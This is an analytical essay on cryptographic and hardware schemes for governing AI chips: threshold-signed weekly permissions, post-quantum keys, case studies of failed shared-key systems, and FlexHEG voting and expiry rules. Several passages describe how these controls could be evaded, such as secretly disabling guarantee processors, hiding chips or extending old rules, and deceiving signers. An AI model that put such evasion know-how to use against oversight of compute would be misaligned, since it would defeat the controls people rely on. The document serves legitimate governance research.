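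A 5-of-7 rule also makes a deliberate pause harder to start, since three signers have to refuse, compared with one under 3-of-3. Someone who thinks the signers will be too slow to act may therefore prefer 3-of-3. But 3-of-3 would stop the world's AI hardware by mistake about three times every two years, and after a few such stops governments would probably force the signers to loosen the rule.

### Why signers fail together

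The low figures for 2-of-3 and 5-of-7 assume that signers fail independently, which is doubtful because they might use the same software, security devices or cloud company. If a shared fault stopped every signer in one week out of 1,000, that alone would create a 5 percent chance of a lapse each year under any rule. The chance under 5-of-7 would rise from 0.2 percent to about 5.2 percent.

*Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes how drand's test network failed. Twelve members had taken part in key generation in May 2023, and at least seven had to sign. Software faults kept two from finishing. A third didn't upgrade its software and lost contact with the rest, and at a fourth, a new employee accidentally overwrote the key. That left eight working members, one more than the minimum. In February 2024, a new software version caused some computers to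 drop encryption on their connections, so they couldn't communicate with the others. The network stopped for about 45 minutes.

The main network wasn't affected, and a test network exists to catch such faults. But the calculation above assumes that a signer who fails one week is available again the next, and several of these members were unavailable for weeks or months. If a 5-of-7 scheme permanently lost two signers, it would need all five of the others every time, and the yearly chance of a lapse would rise to about 93 percent. The group would need to replace lost shares quickly, while it still had enough signers.

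Shared software can also make forgery easier. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, McClurg (2025) reports a bug that had been in the software since June 2024. It let one member send key-generation commands to the other members' computers as if their own operators had typed them. A dishonest member could have approved resharings in the others' names, removed them one after another and lowered the threshold until it could recover the whole private key. McClurg says the team knows that nobody exploited the bug on a major network, because such an attack would have been obvious. The developers released a fix the day after they received the bug report.

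By design, an attacker needed a majority of the members, but because of the bug, one was enough. The same fault would be worse in a chip scheme, because a key wired into the chip would stay valid for the chip's life even if it were stolen. The member who found the bug was writing an independent version of drand in another programming language. If each signer used different software, a mistake in one program would expose only one share. But the programs would have to work together, and the test network failed partly because computers running different versions could not.

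Longer permissions make short failures less harmful. If the bodies still sign every week but each permission is valid for two weeks, the chips stop only after two missed weeks in a row. Under 3-of-3, and with independent failures, this cuts the yearly chance of a shutdown from 79 percent to about 4 percent. The longer period helps less if the cause is a lost key or a political dispute that lasts a month.

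The drawback is that a deliberate pause can also take an extra week to start. The signers can't avoid the delay by sending an early stop message, because owners could block it. As a compromise, chips could slow down after the first missed signature and stop after the second. Buterin's pause is meant to last one or two years, so an extra week matters only if the danger is already developing very fast.

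### Keys that have to last for years

BLS and Schnorr signatures depend on elliptic curves, as ECDSA does, so they are equally vulnerable to a large quantum computer. Splitting the private key among several bodies would not help, because an attacker who calculated the key from the public key wouldn't need any of the shares. The first governments to build such a computer may be among those the lock is supposed to restrain.

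*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to replace vulnerable algorithms. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate elliptic curves and RSA at every approved key size after 2030, advising against their use but not yet forbidding it. On Petrie and Aarne's timetable, a lock that relied only on ECDSA would therefore be out of date at about the time it became common.

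NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. Storing one signature in ordinary on-chip memory would need about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times as many as Petrie allows for a whole block. Ten thousand copies of that memory would still use only about 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors, not counting the circuits for the calculation.

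An ML-DSA key is harder to share among signers than a BLS key. In BLS, each signer only multiplies a point by its share of the key, and the results are easy to combine. An ML-DSA signer makes a candidate signature, tests whether its numbers are small enough, and discards any candidate that would leak information about the key. Signers who share a key have to run this test together without showing one another the rejected candidates.

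In January, NIST (2026) invited researchers to submit threshold schemes, to collect reference material. By October it had listed 60 outline proposals. Three of them, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are threshold versions of ML-DSA, and the teams behind Mithril and TALUS say that patents may apply. Others cover BLS, FROST and threshold ECDSA. In the next stage, NIST will ask for full specifications, open-source code and test results, but it was waiting until after the October talks to confirm the deadlines. A designer choosing a threshold version of ML-DSA today has no finished standard to follow.

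A list of ordinary ML-DSA signatures avoids the problem. Each body would use the existing standard with its own key, and three signatures would total about 7 kilobytes a week. The group could not replace signers by resharing, but it could start with an algorithm that cryptographers have studied for years.

### The findings of late 2026

Years of study now give less assurance that a signature scheme is secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A team nevertheless previewed Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK, in NIST's project that autumn. A manufacturer that had already put HAWK keys into its chips could not have replaced them.

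CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published by a panel of cryptographers on 30 November, examines a quantum algorithm that Anthropic found for some of the structured lattice problems on which ML-DSA relies. As those lattices grow in a certain way, the difficulty of the attack rises much more slowly than experts had believed. ML-DSA instead gains security by adding more lattice components of the same size. Against the current standard, the new attack needs far more computation than older ones. Breaking even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

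*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) likewise concludes that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to move to them faster. That is sensible advice for a website, which can change algorithms again in a few years, but the owner of a locked chip can't do that, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Schemes based on these lattices are less efficient but may give attackers less structure to exploit.

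US agencies issued a separate warning on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the agencies about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the affected cryptography could include the signature algorithm in Petrie's main design.

Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organizations should prepare to switch algorithms instead of trusting a single one. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) applies this goal to hardware too. But Petrie hardwires the key so that nobody can change it. A designer who wants to keep this protection has to choose algorithms that are unlikely to fail together.

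CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A chip could require both an ML-DSA signature and one built only from hashes, so a forger would have to break both. If one algorithm failed, the lock would remain secure and lawful chips would keep running. As with Petrie's mixture of blocks, the drawback is a second set of keys that every signer must protect and never lose.

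Hash-based signatures suit a shared weekly message unusually well. In XMSS, an established hash-based scheme, a key consists of many one-time keys, each of which can safely sign only one message. A key with 1,024 of them would last almost 20 years at one signature a week, and each signature would be about 2,500 bytes. Signing Petrie's individual licences for a million chips would use up the same key in less than a tenth of a second. Two teams in NIST's project have proposed threshold versions of hash-based signatures, but three bodies could use separate keys today.

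The main danger is signing two different messages with the same one-time key, for instance after restoring an old backup, because this could help someone forge a third. The signers could prevent most such accidents by reserving one key for each week, such as key 200 for week 200, because a restored computer would then only sign the same message again. They would also have to settle the wording before they signed. If they approved "week 200" and later wanted to change it to "week 200, half speed", they would need a spare key.

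## Shared keys and expiring permissions in systems already running

The calculated lapse rates for chip signers depend on assumed chances of failure. Other organizations have for years shared keys among several people or issued permissions that expire, and some have had the accidents that chip signers would need to avoid. The routine most like a regular chip authorization protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use.

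### How officers sign for the DNS root

A resolver is a program that looks up internet names for users. Many resolvers use an extension called DNSSEC to check digital signatures on the answers, so that an attacker can't send users to a false address. The signatures form a chain. The managers of the root zone, the list at the top of the system, vouch for the key of .org, and the managers of .org vouch for the key of example.org. Resolvers that make these checks therefore store the same public key for the root all over the world, and they reject signatures that have expired. Locked AI chips would work in much the same way, storing a shared public key and rejecting expired permissions.

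The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the private key at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA is part of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from several countries. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to take part before anyone can use the key. They must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

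The officers usually meet four times a year for what IANA calls a ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) describes a public event with a live broadcast and a script published beforehand. Staff open two safes. One contains the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the private key, and the other contains deposit boxes with the officers' smartcards. Each officer unlocks a box and takes out a card. The device can sign after three cards have been inserted, one at a time. Everyone present checks each step, according to an account reproduced in Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020). A few hours later they seal the parts and return them to the safes.

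This 3-of-7 rule does not use a threshold signature, because the device contains the whole root key and the cards only unlock it. IANA's policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the witnesses. A separate group of seven people keeps shares of a backup key, and any five of them can restore it.

The officers take no part in the daily signing. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a typical ceremony uses the root key to sign a set of working keys, which then sign the root zone for three months. Verisign operates those working keys alone. International bodies that found weekly meetings too burdensome might copy this arrangement for AI chips, but whoever held the working key would then decide each week whether the chips ran.

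### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that one of the safes wouldn't open. IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the contents were secure and the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary. It expected a locksmith to finish on Friday and the officers to meet on Saturday.

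One of the officers recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that a job expected to take "a few hours" took two days. The locksmith, pictured in The Register (2020), spent those days on the floor drilling out a government-grade lock. On Saturday evening IANA's head, Kim Davies, reported that the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). The ceremony could start at midnight, three days and three hours late.

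Internet users noticed nothing, because the officers were signing for the quarter that began on 1 April. The original date had left a margin of 49 days, and the jammed safe caused a delay of only three. But only the required three officers could stay for the extra days. If one had needed to fly home, IANA would have had to find a replacement, change the date or use the other site.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, when the officers couldn't travel. The existing signatures would expire at the start of July, and Domain Incite (2020) reported that networks that check DNSSEC signatures might then stop finding signed sites. IANA held the April ceremony with a handful of staff. Four officers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, and staff acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).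 The ceremony produced signatures for three quarters instead of one, which covered the root until the end of March 2021.

The officers had agreed to this, and it kept the DNS working. But for that ceremony, the organization they are meant to check held their keys. IANA's policy requires emergency procedures for any ceremony that too few officers can attend, so the officers probably couldn't keep the root from working for long. That suits the DNS, where signing is meant to continue. In a chip scheme, the purpose of having signers is that they can refuse, and a procedure for continuing without absent signers could also be used to bypass signers who refuse.

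The 49-day margin would be just as awkward to copy, because a signer can't recall a signature that others already have. If AI chips had run on the root's calendar in 2020 and the signers had decided on a pause the day after the February ceremony, the chips would have kept running for more than four months, until the end of June. If the signers had refused to sign in April, the pause would have started after ten weeks. Once they had signed for three quarters, a pause would have taken eleven months to start. Buterin's weekly permission cuts the wait to at most a week, but if signers have to drill open a safe, they also have at most a week to do it.

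IANA has a partial remedy for the problem of signing far ahead. Each root signature is valid for at most 21 days and normally must expire within 180 days. In an emergency the officers can sign further ahead, but IANA must lock up the extra signatures and release them only as their dates approach. Chip signers could similarly prepare a few weeks' messages and leave them with a custodian, who would release one if an accident kept the signers from meeting. The custodian would have to decide whether a signature was missing because of an accident or a refusal, and anyone who wanted to prevent a pause would pressure the custodian.

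Other parts of the routine would transfer more easily. ICANN's *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* record that two USB drives failed at the February 2024 ceremony, days after staff had tested them, and that staff replaced them with spares. IANA's list of ceremonies shows new holders for at least ten of the fourteen officer posts between 2022 and 2025. Resolvers didn't need a new public key when an officer left, because the officers only unlock the key.

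### Changing the root key

Replacing the root key takes years. IANA generated the current key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically had to detect it for 30 days before they trusted it. ICANN found that over 95 percent of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the key before the changeover on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the changeover had gone as planned but had affected some systems, according to a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027.

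An administrator can repair a resolver that missed the change by installing the new key by hand. A chip with its public key built into its wiring couldn't accept a new one, while a chip that stored the key in protected memory could. Even so, some chips would miss the changeover because they were switched off or in storage. If 5 percent missed it, a data centre with 50,000 chips would lose the use of 2,500 until technicians could update them. The lock would need a safe procedure for these updates, and an owner could try to abuse that procedure to install a false key.

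IANA estimates in its policy that a root key will be in use for about five years, but it signed with the previous one from 2018 to 2026. Replacement took longer partly because IANA changed to new hardware security modules and had to generate another key for them. Chip signers would also depend on their suppliers, which might stop making the equipment while the chips still had years of use left.

### An election that nobody could count

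In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers, lost the ability to decrypt the result of one of its elections. Its members vote through Helios, a system that encrypts the ballots and lets a group of trustees jointly decrypt the totals. The association had three trustees, each with a private key, and its bylaws required all three to take part. According to the association's statement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), this rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

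Members voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill seven posts. One trustee, Moti Yung, then could not help decrypt the result because he had irretrievably lost his private key. The other two trustees still had their keys but could not decrypt the result without his. The association asked members to vote again from 21 November to 20 December, so voting ended 34 days later than planned (IACR, 2025).

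Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. Turner reports that the association also wrote clearer procedures for trustees and changed the rule to 2-of-3. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Readers of *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) noticed that the new rule lets any two trustees decrypt the votes, which the old rule was supposed to prevent. One reader recommended a 3-of-5 rule. Adding one trustee would have been enough, since a 3-of-4 rule stops any two trustees from decrypting the votes by themselves and still works if one key is lost.

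Chip signers would notice a lost key sooner than the association did, because they would use their keys every week. The association's trustees needed theirs only once, after a month of voting. But under a 3-of-3 rule, chips with the public keys in their wiring would still stop working permanently if the signer who lost a key had no backup, whereas the association could generate new keys and ask its members to vote again.

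Backups need regular checks, because people can lose or steal them too. IANA requires the seven people who hold shares of its backup key to prove once a year that they still have them. A similar check would suit chip signers, who might otherwise discover a missing backup only after the original had failed. Ben Adida, who wrote Helios, told The New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers", as quoted by one of Schneier's readers.

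The association called the loss an honest mistake. In a chip scheme, outsiders would struggle to verify such a claim. A body that wanted a pause but feared the political consequences could say that it had lost its key, and a government that had forced a body to withhold its signature could offer the same excuse. Helios shows publicly which trustee's key is missing. Chip signers could publish the same information, but it wouldn't explain why a signature was missing.

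### What Bybit's signers saw

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after all the required signers approved something other than what their screens showed. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) calls it the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency. Bybit kept part of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay off the internet, and several authorized people had to sign before any of it could move.

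Bybit's signers prepared their transactions on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, a forensic review found that Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea, had broken into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. The attackers added code to the website that, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, interfered only when Bybit tried to use its cold wallet.

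The signers then opened what looked like a routine transfer to top up the exchange's online wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the website showed them a legitimate transaction but sent a different one to the devices that held their signing keys. That transaction replaced the program managing the sending wallet with one the attackers controlled. After the signers approved it, the attackers emptied the wallet and quickly dispersed the money.

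Every signature was genuine, and the attackers didn't need to steal or forge a key. A threshold signature therefore wouldn't have helped, and neither would more signers if they had all relied on the same website. The signers lacked a second way to see what the transaction would do, such as a signing device that displayed its effect in plain words.

Buterin's weekly message has an advantage here, because a person can read "week 200" on a very small screen. But attackers who controlled the signers' software could display "week 200" while also collecting signatures for weeks 201 to 300. They could keep these secret and use them to run their own chips through almost two years of a pause. A signing device could prevent this by refusing to sign more than one message a week or to skip a number. Each body could also use a device and software from a different supplier, so attackers would have to deceive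 every signer separately.

Petrie's individual licences would be harder to protect. Billions would be issued every week, each for a random number that means nothing to a human reader, so the signers would have to trust a program to match the numbers to approved owners. If attackers altered the list of owners, the signers might unknowingly license smuggled chips.

The Bybit signers also lost far more than the amount they meant to transfer, because the transaction gave away control of the wallet. Chip signers would sometimes have to approve equally powerful changes, such as moving key shares to a new group. Under IANA's rules, the root key may sign only one kind of record, and before a ceremony IANA must confirm that the working keys come from their operator, either through a chain of earlier keys or by checking separately with a recognized representative. Chip signers could similarly require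 separate confirmation before any change to the group. They could also require a waiting period, since such changes are rarely urgent.

### Products that stopped on the same day

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device, and it usually has an expiry date. Some products stop working properly when a certificate they depend on expires, even though nobody decided to stop them.

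Firefox, for example, normally accepts add-ons, such as ad blockers and password managers, only if Mozilla, its maker, has signed them. Early on 4 May 2019, European time, a certificate that those signatures depended on expired because Mozilla had failed to replace it. Firefox began disabling nearly all add-ons worldwide. Each copy rechecked its add-ons about once a day, so users lost them at different times. Within about half a day, Mozilla began distributing a new certificate through a system it normally used to test features. Full updates followed for people who had turned that system off.

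The lapse also made some users less safe. Tor Browser, which people use to hide their identity online, is built on Firefox. The expiry check was meant to protect users, but it disabled the browser's add-on for blocking potentially dangerous code on websites.

On 9 March 2025, a certificate about ten years old expired in Google's second-generation Chromecast, which plays video from a phone on a television, and in the Chromecast Audio. The hardware was undamaged, but phones could no longer verify that the devices were genuine and would not connect to them. Google began releasing a fix within days. It advised owners not to reset their devices before then, and those who already had generally waited longer for a fix.

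In both cases a single company was responsible for a date it had known for years. Weekly signers would be less likely to forget, because renewal would be part of their normal work. But a chip scheme might also rely on certificates that last much longer than a week, such as those that authenticate a chip's attestation key or the signers' own equipment. A weekly message could then arrive on time and still fail because a ten-year-old certificate it depended on had expired. The public key in Petrie's security blocks has no expiry date, so it avoids this particular problem.

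Repair would be harder for chips than it was for these products. Mozilla and Google could each send new software that changed what their products trusted, and some Firefox users got their add-ons back by setting their computers' clocks back. A chip lock is supposed to prevent both kinds of change, so neither repair would work.

Operators could also make an outage worse by trying to fix it, as the Chromecast owners did. Many technicians respond to a fault by first restarting the machine, but under Petrie's designs a restart would erase the chip's remaining allowance. Staff would need a clear warning before they restarted a machine or turned it off.

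### The off switch in the electricity meter

A smart electricity meter can cut off a home's supply remotely. In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria called these switches a strategic vulnerability, because an attacker who gained control of them could turn off millions of homes without having to damage well-defended power stations. Britain planned to replace 47 million meters, according to a post of the same name on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

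Energy companies wanted the switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. They could move a customer to prepayment without a court order or a visit to the home. In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central control system, orders every meter to disconnect and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the companies can't reconnect them. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, some homes have no power for weeks, and replacing the meters takes years. The attacker might be a hostile state, a disgruntled former employee or a criminal demanding a ransom.

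One possible remedy was to store the public keys of all six big British energy suppliers in every meter. If someone stole one supplier's key, another supplier could take over its customers and restore their electricity. But a thief with any one of the six keys could then take over all the meters. Anderson and Fuloria therefore suggested that a takeover should require two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together. The regulator's key could be kept in a machine that normally allowed only a few thousand takeovers a day, which would limit the damage from a theft.

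These safeguards work differently on chips, which stop by default. Requiring a second signature on an order to disconnect makes sabotage harder, but requiring one on a permission to run makes it easier, because withholding either signature is enough to stop the chip. Limiting the rate of "off" commands doesn't help, because the chip stops when no message arrives.

Anderson and Fuloria also wanted the meter itself to protect households by giving about 14 days' notice before a move to prepayment, so that an attack of this kind would become obvious before anyone lost power. Many prepayment meters already had a red button that released about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough for two or three days in a typical British home, after the credit ran out. Anderson and Fuloria warned that an emergency "on" switch for everyone wouldn't fully solve the problem, because criminals could use it to get free electricity.

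This problem would be more serious for AI chips. A three-day reserve would protect a lawful data centre from a late signature, but in a pause every owner would use the reserve, including those the pause was meant to stop, so the pause would begin three days late. The reserve would also have to work only once for each missed permission, or owners could use it repeatedly to keep running.

For temporary shortages, Anderson and Fuloria preferred raising prices to sending an "off" command. A company could raise a customer's price from 15 pence to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours, and a household whose battery failed could still draw power. The nearest equivalent for chips is a restricted fallback mode, which designers of more flexible locks have proposed.

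They also thought variety gave some protection, which all-or-nothing control removes. Three main makers of electricity meters and six suppliers would produce eighteen combinations, and a mistake or attack that affected one might spare the others.

### What Britain built

Britain kept the remote switch and has installed tens of millions of smart meters, but the government's cybersecurity specialists helped strengthen the design. A licensed company, the Data Communications Company, carries messages between suppliers and meters. The meter rejects any command that could cut off a home unless it has both the supplier's digital signature and a separate cryptographic code from the communications company. The company also holds back commands when a supplier sends more than its agreed limit.

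These safeguards closely resemble the shared control and rate limits that Anderson and Fuloria suggested. The British design also defends against the kind of deception used on Bybit. Before a supplier signs a command that could affect the supply, it must use separate software to check that the encoded message matches the request its staff made. If the communications company's systems fail, nobody can send such a command, and homes keep their electricity.

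The technical safeguards couldn't prevent authorized suppliers from misusing the switch, because the suppliers had the right keys and their commands were valid. In early 2023 the regulator, Ofgem, asked suppliers to suspend forced moves to prepayment, including remote ones, after reports that suppliers had imposed prepayment on vulnerable customers. The regulator protected customers because it could set rules for how suppliers used the switch. Buterin's three bodies would also need such rules, and someone with the authority to enforce them.

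### Comparing the failures

| Case | Who had to sign | What went wrong | Time to repair | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root, February 2020 | 3 of 7 officers | A safe jammed | Three days, with no interruption | Faulty equipment, which a seven-week margin absorbed |
| IACR election | All 3 trustees | One lost a key | 34 days and a second vote | Too many required signers |
| Bybit | Several authorized people | They saw a false transaction | The attackers dispersed the money | Poor information |
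| Firefox add-ons | One company | A certificate expired | First repairs in about half a day | No grace period |
| Chromecast | One company | A certificate expired | Several days or longer | No grace period |

If a thief could disconnect millions of homes with one supplier's key, the main cause of the blackout that Anderson and Fuloria feared would be too few signers. Having too few signers may also have contributed to the two certificate failures, since a second organization that tracked expiry dates separately might have noticed that the certificates were about to expire.

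The remedies aren't interchangeable. A grace period would have given Mozilla and Google time to replace their certificates before customers noticed, but it wouldn't have recovered the cryptographers' lost key. A fourth trustee would have saved the cryptographers' election if the threshold had stayed at three, but a fourth signer at Bybit would probably have seen the same false screen as the others.

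## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: voting rules, expiry and deadlock

Rival governments that shared control of AI chips would sometimes want different things, and each might gain if the other's chips stopped, whereas the DNS officers, the cryptographers' trustees and Bybit's signers all wanted their shared systems to keep working. The most developed proposal for how governments might share control despite this is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces it, and is the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

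FlexHEG puts a second processor, the guarantee processor, beside each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can report or block what the chip does. One rule might stop the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model passes a safety test. The rules are software, and the signers can replace them with a signed update. The signers can therefore allow some uses of the chips and block others, whereas Buterin's three bodies can only decide whether the chips run.

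### What changed from the original idea

The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of the four authors of the first report. In the original version, the chips would enforce the agreed rules entirely by themselves, using bug-free software and an unbreakable enclosure. Governments wouldn't need to know who owned a chip or where it was. An update could also permanently limit later updates, so that no future government could use the chips for surveillance.

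Under the design in davidad's February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, a chip's owner can rely on it not to secretly leak or alter data, and the governing authority can rely on it to stop the owner from running forbidden computations. New rules could arrive about every ten minutes, fast enough for an emergency, through a link that lets data in but not out. A quorum of signers could also change the quorum itself, so one country could start a scheme and later admit others without new hardware.

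By April, Petrie and colleagues considered key parts of this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect intent, because a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to check. Owners would therefore have to tell the authorities something about their work. It would also be unreasonable to trust a new enclosure completely, so inspectors would have to visit and would need a register of owners and locations.

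Permanent limits on later rules are harder still. They require a precise definition of ideas such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of software that has to be right the first time because nobody can change it afterwards. Even if engineers managed this, the governments writing the rules might not want to limit which rules they can adopt later.

The 2025 reports therefore treat enforced rules as only one option. Chips could instead produce evidence of what they have done, and governments could respond to violations in other ways. Petrie and colleagues think this option, without forced updates, would probably come closest to the spirit of the original. But rivals who want rules that nobody can quickly abandon have to decide who signs them.

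### The basic arrangement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a simple configuration for setting the rules that chips enforce. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and every guarantee processor would receive their public keys during assembly. All approvers must sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip locks when its rules expire. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

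If the software had no expiry date, owners who disliked a new rule could keep running the old version. The first versions might last only a month, so developers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, unless AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. In their report on the hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could also need a periodic licence that states the oldest version they may run.

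The extension separates the decision to change the rules from the decision to keep the chips running. Buterin's scheme combines them, so under his 3-of-3 rule one refusal stops every chip. With the extension, one refusal leaves the old rules in force, and the chips stop only if too few signers agree to extend them. Disagreement therefore favours the existing rules, even when they are too loose for a new danger.

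### Three blocs and a deadline

Suppose the signers are blocs A, B and C. Version 8 of the rules limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations and expires on 31 March. In February, A and B become alarmed by new evidence and propose version 9, which would lower the limit to 10²⁵. C is planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and refuses to sign.

If the scheme had no extension, every chip would lock on 1 April. C could offer its signature in late March in return for something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs. Its own chips would stop too, so its threat to withhold the signature is most credible if C has few chips in the scheme or depends on them less than the others do.

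If a majority can extend the rules, A and B can renew version 8 without C, and C loses its bargaining power. But renewing version 8 also lets C go ahead with its training run. To prevent that, A and B could refuse the extension and let everyone's chips approach the deadline until C accepts version 9. Aarne and Petrie point out that any two of three signers could hold the system hostage in this way. A and B might use this power to get a safety limit, or to make C hand over its technology.

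Changing how many signatures an extension needs creates a different problem, because the same signatures can also secretly keep old rules in force.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can force a shutdown by refusing | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three blocs together | Any one bloc |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Any one bloc | Only all three blocs together |

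Threshold signatures involve the same trade-off between forging and blocking. More signers would ease it. With five blocs and a 3-of-5 rule for extensions, either kind of abuse would take three blocs, but all five would have to agree on each new version.

### A bloc that has freed its own chips

The deadline is most dangerous if it no longer binds one bloc's chips. Suppose C secretly finds a way to disable the guarantee processors on its own chips. If extensions required every signature, C could refuse to sign, and on 1 April A's and B's chips would lock while C's kept running.

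A majority extension prevents that shutdown, but it doesn't make the blocs equal again. Version 8 still limits A's and B's chips, and A and B can't lift those limits without C's signature, so C would be the only bloc free to train larger models. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

A and B could go back to making chips without guarantee processors, but that would be slow. The blocs could instead agree in advance that any two of them may suspend the limits if they find that the third has cheated. This would help A and B respond if C cheated, but they could also use it to escape the limits by falsely accusing C.

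### Old rules in secret

Suppose C gives in and all three blocs sign version 9 on 1 March. An owner who doesn't install it can run version 8 for another 30 days. B and C could then secretly extend version 8 and send the extension to a few of their own data centres. The chips there would be unable to detect that version 9 existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes such a plot harder, but it also makes it easier for a few parties to extract concessions by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips use rollback protection and attest to the version they are running. This works for chips that inspectors can find, but a government could claim that 5,000 chips had gone missing in transit and run them at a hidden site.

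The authorities could respond to missing chips by licensing each device separately and stopping the licences for any chip that disappeared. That would bring back the selective control that Buterin's shared message is meant to remove.

Another option is to keep each bloc's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign an extension that conflicted with a newer version. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The safeguard would fail if a bloc kept a second copy of its key, and Petrie and Aarne note that proving a signer has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. Chips could also reject any extension that did not appear in a public log, so that the other blocs would at least find out about it.

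### Votes instead of vetoes

When every signer must agree to a new rule, the government least worried about a risk effectively decides how much of that risk to allow. Adding signers makes it more likely that one of them will be more relaxed than the rest, and it lengthens negotiations. But with only a few signers, smaller states have little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could share one signature.

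Under a t-of-n voting rule, large states could have more votes than small ones, and a multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get a vote. Petrie and Aarne add that different changes could need different majorities. For example, A, B and C might agree in advance that any two could set the training limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A and B could then have passed version 9 without C, but they couldn't have banned training altogether.

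A majority could also abuse its votes by passing a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country, or by threatening to pass one to make a leading country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to demand enough votes to block a change. They put this blocking share at n − t votes, but the correct figure is n − t + 1. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it, because a state with only 33 leaves the others the 67 they need.

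Two states could each hold a blocking share of 34 votes, leaving 32 for the rest of the world. A third state couldn't have one too, because the three would need 102 votes. If a change needed 75 votes, the blocking share would fall to 26, and three states could each hold one, using 78 votes in total. Giving more states a veto requires a voting rule closer to unanimity.

One argument for letting the others outvote a major state is that they might need to restrain one that was becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were uncertain which of them would become too powerful. But the countries that lead in AI today can probably guess that it would be one of them.

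In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. Unless such changes need more votes than other updates, any group large enough to pass an update could permanently expel everyone else. The states could require unanimity for changes of membership, but then they couldn't replace a member that had lost its key, because that member couldn't sign. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, lists lost keys and changes of voters among its open questions.

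### Computing that nobody can switch off

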